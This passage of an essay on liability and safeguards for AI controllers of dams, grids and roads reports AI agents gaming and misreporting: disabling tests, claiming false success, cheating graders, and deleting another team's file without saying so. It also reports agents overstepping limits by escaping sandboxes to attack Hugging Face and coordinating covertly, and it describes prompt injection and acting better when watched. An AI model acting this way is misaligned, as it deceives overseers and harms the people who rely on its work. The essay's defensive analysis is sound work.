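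The limit exists mainly because one blackout can harm millions of people, and a utility that had to compensate them all would pass the cost on to its customers. But the limit also weakens the incentive to test a controller thoroughly. A utility that skipped one sensible test might be careless without being grossly negligent. Ruth would have a better chance if engineers had warned the utility about the fault and it had kept the controller running anyway. She might also argue that the tariff does not bind her because she was using the road, not buying electricity, but a court could then decide that the utility owed her no duty.

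### Wivenhoe Dam, January 2011

The most detailed test of how courts judge people who operate infrastructure comes from Queensland, Australia. Working under a written flood manual, four engineers rather than a learned controller decided how much water to release from Wivenhoe Dam, upstream of Brisbane, and from the smaller Somerset Dam.

The dams store drinking water and hold back floods, and these purposes conflict. Releasing water early makes room for heavy rain but wastes water if the rain never comes. Between 9 and 11 January 2011, 350 to 400 millimetres fell above the dams. By the morning of 11 January, water was entering Wivenhoe at more than 10,000 cubic metres a second, and the engineers had to release very large amounts of water to protect the dam itself. Thousands of homes and businesses flooded.

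Rodriguez & Sons, a company with a sports shop in Brisbane, sued on behalf of about 6,870 flood victims. The defendants were Seqwater, the public authority that owned the dams and employed two of the four engineers; SunWater, a state-owned contractor that employed the senior engineer; and the State of Queensland, which employed the fourth. In November 2019 the Supreme Court of New South Wales found all three liable for the engineers' negligence (*Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority*, 2019).

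The manual was central to that finding. Only some of its gate procedures had the force of law, but every relevant expert agreed that the engineers had to follow the manual. The judge, Robert Beech-Jones, read it as requiring them to use rainfall forecasts and to prioritise four objectives in this order: keeping the dams safe, protecting the cities, keeping rural bridges open, and ending the flood with full reservoirs.

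Beech-Jones found that the engineers had based their releases on rain that had already fallen and planned no more than 12 to 15 hours ahead, but water takes about 26 hours to travel from Wivenhoe to central Brisbane. Until midnight on 10 January, they also held releases low enough to keep the remaining bridges open, although urban flooding was by then almost certain. The Supreme Court of New South Wales called these "systemic failures to apply the Manual that they had drafted" rather than mistakes made in the heat of the moment.

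The claimants still had to prove that better decisions would have kept the shop dry. At the flood's peak, the river at Moggill, a Brisbane suburb, carried at least 10,420 cubic metres a second, and releases from Wivenhoe made up between 39% and 51% of that. The rest of the flow alone exceeded 4,000 cubic metres a second, the manual's estimate of where damage would begin, so some properties would probably have flooded whatever the engineers did.

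Ronald Christensen, an American civil engineer, simulated ten other ways of operating the dams. The defendants cross-examined him for 22 days, arguing among other things that hindsight had shaped the simulations. The judge, Beech-Jones, accepted three of the ten. A second expert's model estimated the depth of flooding in squares ten metres across. Under the simulation that the judge used, the shop stayed dry, but the claimants could not show that a storage site where another victim kept a shipping container would also have stayed dry.

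Ruth would need a similar simulation. Engineers could replay that morning with a working radar unit and see what limit the policy would have posted. They would then have to show that the driver behind her would have slowed down, which is harder because many drivers ignore the signs.

### The appeal

The judge gave Seqwater 50% of the responsibility, SunWater 30% and the state 20%. SunWater and the state settled for A$440 million, which a court approved in May 2021, according to Maurice Blackburn, the claimants' law firm. That comes to about A$64,000 per claimant before costs. Seqwater appealed, and the New South Wales Court of Appeal cleared it in September 2021.

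The court decided that the trial judge had used the wrong standard. Under section 36 of Queensland's Civil Liability Act, a public authority is liable for the way it performs its functions only if its conduct was so unreasonable that no such authority could properly consider it reasonable. Hearsay, a barristers' journal, quotes the court's four grades of conduct, which show how much difference this makes:

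| Conduct | Negligent by the ordinary standard? | Negligent under section 36? |
|---|---|---|
| The right course, even if someone might be harmed | No | No |
| An error of judgment, but not an unreasonable one | No | No |
| Something a reasonable person taking precautions would not have done | Yes | No |
| Something nobody in that position could consider reasonable | Yes | Yes |

Ordinary carelessness falls in the third row. A private company would have to pay for it, but a Queensland authority would not.

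The trial judge and the appeal court also read the manual differently. Engineers had to predict how high the lake would rise before they chose a strategy, and the trial judge's reading assumed that they would release no water. The strategy that protected rural bridges applied up to 68.5 metres. If the lake would reach 69 metres with the gates shut but only 68 with the planned releases, engineers could use that strategy only if they counted the releases. The appeal court rejected the assumption of no releases because it could make engineers act against urban flooding when there was no risk of any, as Maurice Blackburn explains. The court called the manual "a practical document addressed to engineers, not lawyers".

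Seqwater therefore won because the court applied a lower standard and read the manual more flexibly. According to Barry Nilsson's *Water authority levels a dam good defence* (2021), the court also thought that consensus among four trained and experienced engineers counted against a finding of extreme unreasonableness.

In April 2022 the High Court of Australia refused to hear an appeal, so the claimants lost the half of the liability that the trial judge had assigned to Seqwater. Hearsay reports that they recovered 50% of their damages, but it also puts the total in the billions, so A$440 million was probably less than half of their losses. Paul Tully, a councillor and flood victim, called the decision the final "kick in the guts" in The New Daily's *Queensland flood victims lose High Court fight* (2022). The ruling settled Seqwater's liability but gave people like Tully no new reason to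 trust Seqwater. A lawful decision can still be a poor one, and the appeal court's second and third rows allow many such decisions.

### A policy in place of the manual

If a learned policy had run the dams, a court could not have used that policy the way the judges used the manual. Engineers can depart from a manual, and the trial judge found negligence by comparing their actions with it. A controller always follows its policy, so its actions could never fall below a standard set by that policy.

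The standard would have to come from something people had written, such as the safety guards, the purchase contract's requirements or the operators' instructions. In Ruth's case, the guards allowed 70. If the agency had written nothing else about false readings, she would have to rely on expert evidence about what a competent agency would have done. Few learned controllers are in service, so experts would have little common practice to describe. Even in the Wivenhoe case, the defendants failed to show an accepted practice that excused the engineers, because other dams had different manuals.

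Even a readable document can leave courts in disagreement, as the two Wivenhoe judgments show. A frozen policy would make part of the argument easier, because engineers could run it on the rainfall of January 2011 and see exactly how much water it would have released. They would still need to know how much it should have released, which the flood manual partly answered by ranking its objectives. A reward function weights objectives instead, so a large enough gain on a minor one can outweigh a loss on an important one. An agency that wants to always put protecting a city ahead of keeping a bridge open should write that priority down separately and test the policy against it.

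The appeal court's remark about consensus also applies poorly to learned controllers. When four engineers agree, each has had a chance to notice a mistake, but sixty-seven copies of one policy will agree because they are copies, so their agreement provides no such check.

Operators may take on legal risk when they depart from instructions. The trial judge held that a competent engineer could not refuse to follow a flood manual simply because they disagreed with it. Crown Law's *Application of s 36 of the Civil Liability Act 2003 (Qld)*, by lawyers for the Queensland government, adds that the fact that Seqwater's engineers had kept to the senior engineer's strategy was relevant to its liability. If an agency tells its staff to rely on a learned controller, they may be legally safer leaving a doubtful setting alone than changing it, and the law would then add to automation bias.

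An agency can avoid this by writing down when staff must step in. For example, it could tell them to lower the limit by hand whenever a camera shows a queue beyond a 70 sign. An operator who lowered it would have the agency's backing, and if nobody lowered it before Ruth's crash, she could point to a specific failure.

Under Queensland's dam-safety law, an owner that followed the approved manual was not liable for honest acts done without negligence. The state took on any liability the owner would otherwise have had. A similar law for learned controllers could protect operators who kept to approved limits while still giving injured people someone to claim from. The government that approved the limits would then have a financial reason to examine them carefully.

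### What a supplier's contract can leave out

Ruth has no contract with the company that sold the controller, so the warranties it gave the agency would probably not help her. In the United States she could claim that the product was defective, but the law varies by state and is less settled for software alone than for a physical device such as a radar unit. The supplier would answer that its software had worked correctly on false data. She would reply that sensors often fail, so a competent designer would have planned for that failure.

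The contract matters more to the agency, which may want the supplier to repay whatever it owes Ruth. Seqwater tried this in the Wivenhoe case, claiming that SunWater had broken their agreement for flood management services and should cover Seqwater's legal costs and any damages it owed to flood victims. The trial judge rejected the claim because these sums were "consequential loss", which the agreement excluded. An agency that accepts the same wording from a software supplier could pay for a crash that the software caused and recover nothing. It should ask for an explicit promise to cover claims by injured people (an indemnity) that overrides the exclusion.

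An indemnity protects an agency only to the extent that the supplier can pay. SunWater's insurers refused to cover its liability for the flood because its policies excluded claims arising from professional services provided for a fee. SunWater argued that it had supplied people, not services, but lost in three courts, according to *High Court rejects SunWater Wivenhoe dispute appeal application*. SunWater belonged to the state, and the victims still received their settlement. A start-up in the same position might go bankrupt. Before signing, an agency should read the supplier's insurance policy and check in particular whether running a controller for a monthly fee counts as a professional service.

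### The European Union's new rules

In the European Union, new product-liability rules in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) would make Ruth's claim against the supplier easier. They cover products that companies first sell or put into service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December, which would have left products launched that day under neither the old directive nor the new one.

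The directive counts both software and electricity as products. Ruth would have to prove that the controller was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider whether the product can keep learning after sale and, if it is meant to prevent damage, whether it failed to do so. A sign meant to warn drivers of queues that shows 70 in front of one seems to be a clear example of such a failure.

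If she showed that her claim was plausible, a court could also order the supplier to disclose relevant records, with protection for trade secrets. The court could require the supplier to present them in an easily understood form, so handing over a file of network weights might not be enough.

A court would presume that the controller was defective in any of these situations:

- The supplier fails to disclose the evidence.
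- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, Ruth would need to show only that a defect, or its link to the crash, was likely, and the court would then presume it. This is probably the most valuable rule for someone injured by a neural network, although the supplier can still rebut any of the presumptions.

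The supplier might argue that the defect did not exist when it sold the system, but it cannot use this defence if the defect comes from software, updates or missing safety updates that remain under its control. It could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence. That argument would be weak here because a stuck sensor is a familiar fault.

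Contracts cannot limit what the supplier owes Ruth, and another driver's carelessness does not reduce it. If the radar's manufacturer is also liable, she can recover the full amount from either company. The Wivenhoe claimants lacked this protection because the trial judge had divided responsibility between the three defendants, so when Seqwater won its appeal, they lost the half of their damages assigned to it. The appeal court doubted that Queensland law allowed this division but did not have to decide.

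It is less clear when an agency would count as a manufacturer. The directive counts anyone who develops a product for their own use, and anyone who substantially modifies one outside the original manufacturer's control and puts it into service. A city that retrained a control policy on its own traffic might qualify. But "putting into service" means using a product in the course of a commercial activity, and a highway authority could argue that running a public road is not commercial. If a court agreed, Ruth would have to sue the authority under national law, which may include immunities like New York's.

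The right to compensation normally expires ten years after a product goes on the market, and only a substantial modification restarts the period. Traffic equipment can last longer than that. If a controller received small updates for 11 years and then caused a crash, its supplier could argue that the claim came too late, even if the latest update was a month old.

The directive also covers only some kinds of harm. People can claim compensation for death, injury, lost personal data, and damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work. As a company claiming for a flooded shop, Rodriguez & Sons could not have used the directive. A pedestrian whose only loss is a long wait at a red light could not use it either.

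## Which safeguards would hold for more capable autonomous systems

The learned controllers on highways, grids and water plants repeatedly choose a few numbers. Drayton Valley's controller, for example, can only choose set-points within ranges that operators fix. AI agents built on language models do much more varied work. An agent receives a goal in ordinary words, plans its own steps and uses tools such as a web browser, a database or a program that runs code. Suppose a water utility asks one to cut next year's chemical bill without lowering water quality. The agent might read ten years of plant records, write software to analyse them, email suppliers for prices and change the settings of the dosing program.

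Six safeguards gave people reason to rely on the narrow controllers. Some would partly work for the utility's agent, and others would need replacing:

| Safeguard | With narrow controllers | With a general agent | Possible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list of actions | Five speed limits, or a dose within a range | Fails | Few tools, each with its own permissions |
| Written constraints | Four rules on Interstate 24 | Cover only the dangers someone foresaw | Hard limits on the worst outcomes, general instructions for the rest |
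| Checks the controller cannot alter | Safety guards, conflict monitors | Fail if the agent can reach them | Separate equipment and passwords |
| Outside measurement | Cameras, river monitoring | Partly holds | Private tests of each version, records of real use |
| Safe fallback | Stored timings, manual dosing | Holds for work that people can undo | Backups, working copies, staff who can take over |
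| Agency with legal duties | TDOT, the city of South Bend | Partly holds | Records that identify each agent, a duty to report incidents |

Most of the evidence on agents comes from programming and security tests. Within infrastructure, the nearest case is an assistant for grid operators.

### eGridGPT

The US National Renewable Energy Laboratory (now the National Laboratory of the Rockies) developed eGridGPT to help control room operators interpret data and make decisions. It combines a language model with a digital twin, a simulation that follows the real grid. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) calls for rigorous testing and human oversight, and lists validation and certification among the remaining challenges.

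As of December 2025, eGridGPT was still advisory. Kroposki's slides from the laboratory, *Generative AI for Grid Operations*, describe no live use in a control room. They suggest that eGridGPT could run 1,000 outage scenarios in 30 minutes or sort through 1,000 alarms an hour. An operator could not investigate that many alarms individually, because one would arrive every 3.6 seconds on average.

In one example, substations stop sending measurements, lines become overloaded and the grid's frequency falls. The software proposes to reset a data link, rerun a calculation and change the output of generators, and the operator approves or rejects each step. Rerunning a calculation unnecessarily does no harm, but changing generator output unnecessarily can. A good screen would make the generator request look different from the other two, so that an operator who has just approved two steps does not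 approve the third out of habit.

Kroposki notes that the grid's security rules currently allow no cloud services, so the laboratory wants the software to run on a utility's own computers. This keeps control-room data off outside servers, but it may also limit the choice of model. Utilities can download open-weight models and run them on their own machines, but companies offer most of the strongest models only through the cloud. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in recent tests by the security company Gray Swan, four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of cases, compared with 0.8% for the best closed model. The security rules could therefore lead utilities towards less reliable models.

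The laboratory's next step is to automate the simulations fully, which poses little danger while operators still decide what to do with the results. But Kroposki's list of future control-room functions includes automation "especially in emergency condition", when operators have the least time to notice that the software has misread the situation. CISA and its partners advise nearly the opposite, that language models should almost certainly not make safety decisions.

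### What an agent can do, and what it can read

An engineer can examine each of the five limits that a Nashville sign may show. An agent that picks from 20 tools at each of 30 steps has

20³⁰ ≈ 10³⁹

possible sequences, even before counting what it types into each tool. Nashville's signs also produce an enormous number of sequences, but the guards can judge each limit from local traffic and the neighbouring signs. An agent's steps may be harmless individually and harmful together. The utility's agent may need to read customer records and send emails, but it must not email the records to a supplier.

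The utility could restore a short list of possible actions by giving the agent a read-only copy of the plant records, taking away its email and letting it only draft changes to the dosing program. The agent would then be an adviser, much like Traffic-R1, whose timing plans experts review before use. This would be much safer, but the utility would lose some of the savings that made an agent attractive, because people would again have to send the emails and approve the changes.

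Narrow controllers are also safer because they take few inputs. The Nashville policy receives five numbers, and a false one can mislead it but can't give it a new goal. An agent that reads emails and documents can be redirected by text planted in them, an attack known as indirect prompt injection. If the utility's agent reads suppliers' emails, any supplier could try this. Faisal reports that attacks on one Nvidia model succeeded "in 94.3% of 15 attempts", which probably means a 94.3% chance that at least one of 15 attempts works. Google's newest models were among the most resistant on this test although they cheated more than OpenAI's, so a good score on one weakness is little evidence of a good score on another.

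### Rules for dangers that nobody listed

A speed limit can go wrong in only a few ways, so the Nashville engineers could cover most of them with four rules. In one of Gray Swan's tests, which Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished the task without reporting the deletion. A rule against deleting files in use is easy to write, but someone would have to think of it beforehand, along with every other harmful way to free up space.

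Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that Microsoft has proposed more general rules in a 37-page draft code of conduct, meant to guide the development of AI models from 2027. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. The second requirement applies even in situations that nobody listed.

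Microsoft's draft also gives much weaker protection than a safety guard, because a model has to learn to follow it. Training penalties alone did not stop the Nashville policy from dropping the speed limit too sharply, so its engineers added the mask. Nobody knows how to write a mask against "working around the rules". Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training when it was published, so there was no evidence of how well its models would comply.

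The utility will need both fixed limits and general instructions. Fixed limits can cap the dose, the agent's spending and the number of files it can delete. General instructions can cover the rest, as long as the utility can tolerate the agent sometimes breaking them.

### Checks within an agent's reach

The Nashville policy can't edit its safety guards because it can only choose among speed limits. An agent that writes code, however, may have access to the tests meant to catch its mistakes.

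*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real programming sessions. It found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of sessions, and severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in about 2%. Some agents added changes to the main version of a program without authorisation or falsely claimed that a reviewing agent had approved their work. Others reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests, then disabled them.

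Isolation can fail too. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment that should have been offline and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and code. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive the program that scored them. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also hacked into companies from a supposedly secure environment.

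The conflict monitor in a traffic-signal cabinet is a better model for checking agents than the Nashville guards, because it takes no instructions from the controller. The water utility could build a maximum dose limit into the pump's hardware and keep the passwords for changing that limit on a machine with no connection to the agent. It should also hire someone to try to get past these barriers, since engineers at leading AI companies have been wrong about what their agents could reach.

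A second AI could review the agent's work, but rejecting a cheat may not stop other agents from cheating. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six leading models. Agents worked on tasks with automated checks and could see what their teammates had submitted. Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, and 70% did so again on a new problem. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

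Vaid concludes that rejection offers little protection. That may be too pessimistic about AI reviewers, because 34% is far below 94% and close to the 33% who cheated in another experiment before seeing any teammate's work. But most agents copied a cheat that was simply labelled "rejected", so the utility should also hide rejected work from other agents.

Retries are another problem. If a reviewer catches a fraction d of cheats, and an agent submits k different ones, the chance that at least one gets through is

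1 − dᵏ

The Nashville mask blocks a forbidden limit every time, however often the controller tries one. A reviewer that catches 90% of cheats would let at least one of ten through about 65% of the time, if its errors are independent. The utility should therefore stop a task and call a person after the first rejected cheat, instead of sending the work back for another try.

### Measuring how often agents cheat

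Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate at 0.8%. Two models in Google's Gemini 4 family scored 8.0% and 18.6%, while Faisal gives 62.8% for the older Gemini 3.8 Flash, the worst of the 20 models. Approval of one version is therefore weak evidence about the next, just as tests of a frozen traffic policy don't cover its retrained successor.

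If these rates held for a utility that gave agents 200 tasks a day, the best model would cheat once or twice a day and the worst about 126 times. The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%, for example, has a range of 1.2% to 7.8%, or about 2 to 16 cheats a day. The utility's own rate could also be quite different, because its tasks might offer more or fewer chances to cheat.

Outside measurement matters more for agents than for speed signs because agents can give false accounts of their own work. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and all five cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. An agency should therefore rely on logs that the agent cannot edit, not on the agent's summary of what it did.

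Reading the logs is difficult, however. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, encourages evaluators to use software that searches agents' transcripts for cheating, but cautions that its own figures show what its tool detected and may miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids some of this uncertainty by planting shortcuts in the tasks, so that a program can tell whether an agent took one. A utility could do the same with a fake "skip the water-quality check" setting in a copy of its dosing software. This would reliably measure use of the planted shortcut but reveal less about others.

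Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so developers can't train on them, and says it pays for its public tests itself. But it also sells private evaluations to AI developers and is working with Nvidia on 12 more tests. Utilities often face the same conflict of interest when the people who know a system best work for companies that sell it.

Testing an agent can also be dangerous. The Nashville engineers could test their policy open-loop, but an agent's later steps depend on what its earlier ones did, so testers have to let it act on something. *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) reports that agents powered by the two companies' models took unauthorised actions online during a UK safety evaluation. A utility would need a realistic copy of its systems with no outside connections, and building one might cost more than the agent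 saves.

### When someone stops the agent

Switching off the learned policy at a junction returns the signals to their stored timings within a cycle or so. But if a utility stops an autonomous agent halfway through a task, the agent may already have deleted files, placed an order and changed some settings but not others. Before anyone can take over, the utility has to work out what the agent did.

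Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 complaints about AI agents from public posts. A language model rated the harm as irreversible or critical in 3.4% of them and as minor or negligible in almost 79%, but nobody has verified the events. People seldom post about sessions in which nothing went wrong, so these figures don't measure how often agents cause harm. They suggest that users can recover from most of the failures they report, though a programmer who loses an afternoon's work can recover more easily than a town that has received badly treated water.

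Utilities should therefore set up a fallback before an agent starts a task. The agent could work on a copy of the dosing program, and a person could compare the copy with the original before replacing the original. The utility needs to require approval before the agent does anything that can't be undone, such as sending an email or releasing water. It also needs employees who can still do the work without the agent, and drills to keep them in practice.

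Microsoft's shutdown rule addresses a problem that narrow controllers do not have. A dosing policy cannot control its own power switch, but an agent with access to the computer it runs on might be able to start another copy of itself or change the schedule that stops it. The agent should be unable to change its off switch, just as a dosing policy is unable to change the maximum dose, so that stopping the agent does not depend on how well it learned to accept shutdown.

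### Who is responsible for an agent's actions?

The law can still hold an agency responsible when the agency uses a more capable system. New York City, for example, cannot delegate its duty to keep roads reasonably safe, however capable a contractor's software is. Responsibility for the power grid is also clear. Choi and colleagues note that US reliability coordinators have ultimate authority over the grid's reliability, and the coordinators keep that authority when eGridGPT is used only to advise them.

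Legal duties help injured people only if someone can trace the harm to its source. On Interstate 24, TDOT owns the equipment, and the signs' logs record what they posted. An agent on the internet can be much harder to identify. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to use as a message board. Some edited it under what looked like an administrator's name, with one Latin letter replaced by an almost identical Cyrillic one. Moody also says OpenAI seems to have known about the incident for many months without disclosing it.

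The utility could give each agent its own account and record which model, version and employee were behind every action. Outsiders would also need a rule that requires an agent's owner to come forward if the agent damages their systems. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later. A small waterworks might have taken much longer to notice an attack and might never have found out whose agents were responsible.

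Regulators also need standards that the public can examine. Hiscott and colleagues report that the White House has announced a framework for evaluating the capabilities of leading AI models but is not releasing it. South Bend residents can read in the court's decree how much sewage the city may discharge, but they have no comparable way to judge whether the federal tests of AI models are demanding enough.

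### The dispute over transfer

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that institutions can adapt to advanced AI but need serious reform. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what the models can do. They want a broad set of defences centred on resilience, with making models behave well as only one part. For example, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, so they would study how to make trials faster without making them less safe.

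Their argument builds on *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, reject the idea that it is akin to a separate species, and argue that high-stakes fields adopt it slowly, largely because of safety. The history of eGridGPT fits this view. A year after the laboratory's 2024 report, language models had improved a great deal, but eGridGPT was still an adviser and the grid's security rules still kept cloud services out.

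Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gives a reason to doubt that experience with ordinary technology carries over to AI. "We're catching our AIs lying," he told the New York Times, in remarks that Prospect quotes. He believed that the systems knew their statements were false and had been neither instructed nor intentionally trained to lie. If so, an agency can't assume that training has produced what the designers wanted, or rely on the system's own answers to find out.

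An agent may behave better when it detects a test, which is a serious objection to approving infrastructure controllers by testing. A voltage policy cannot do this, because it receives the same numbers from a recorded storm as from a live one, but an agent might notice from file names, dates or missing connections that it is being tested. A high cheating rate is still informative, because an agent that cheats in 62.8% of runs is not hiding it from the testers. A rate of 0.8% could mean that the agent rarely cheats, or that it cheats less when it appears to be under observation.

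Moody thinks that talk of agents going "rogue" treats software as a person and hides other important issues. One is what a company rewarded during training. In the crossroads policy that Kwesiga and colleagues trained, the longer waits at quiet turns came from the reward, not from any intention. An agent that learns to satisfy a scorer instead of doing the task has a similar fault. Narrow controllers therefore offer a lesson about general agents, although a general agent has many more ways to satisfy the scorer. The practical danger also doesn't depend on motive, since a disabled test is useless whether or not the software "meant" to disable it.

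Slow adoption protects an institution only from the systems it would otherwise have adopted, which is a weakness in Kapoor and colleagues' position. A waterworks can take as long as it likes to approve an agent for its own use, but Hugging Face had no say over the agents that attacked it in July. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, makes a weaker objection. It suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which is no evidence that the essay is false.

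Their best answer to that is resilience. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they look for defences that do not depend on every model behaving well. Water utilities already have some, such as tanks of treated water and pumps that staff can run by hand, which help whether the wrong dose came from a tired operator, a learned policy or an intruder's agent. A shutdown rule that a model must learn to obey, or a model's report on its own work, is useful only if the model behaves as its designers intended.

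They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. Keeping voltage within limits is easy to verify, which helps the people who train a controller and the people who check it. Cutting the chemical bill without lowering water quality is harder to verify, because damage to a membrane may take months to appear. People can still judge some open-ended work, as expert reviewers did when they rejected research papers written by AI agents. But a small utility has few experts available to review everything an agent produces.

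Better data could settle part of the disagreement. Gray Swan measures cheating in designed scenarios, while the study of 8,600 programming sessions measured evasion and false reports in real work, so their percentages aren't comparable. Researchers could apply one definition of cheating to each version of a model, both in tests and in logged everyday use. If the versions that cheat least in tests also cheat least at work, agencies could extend the approval methods they already use for controllers. If the rankings differ, a utility could learn very little from test scores about how an agent will behave in its plant.
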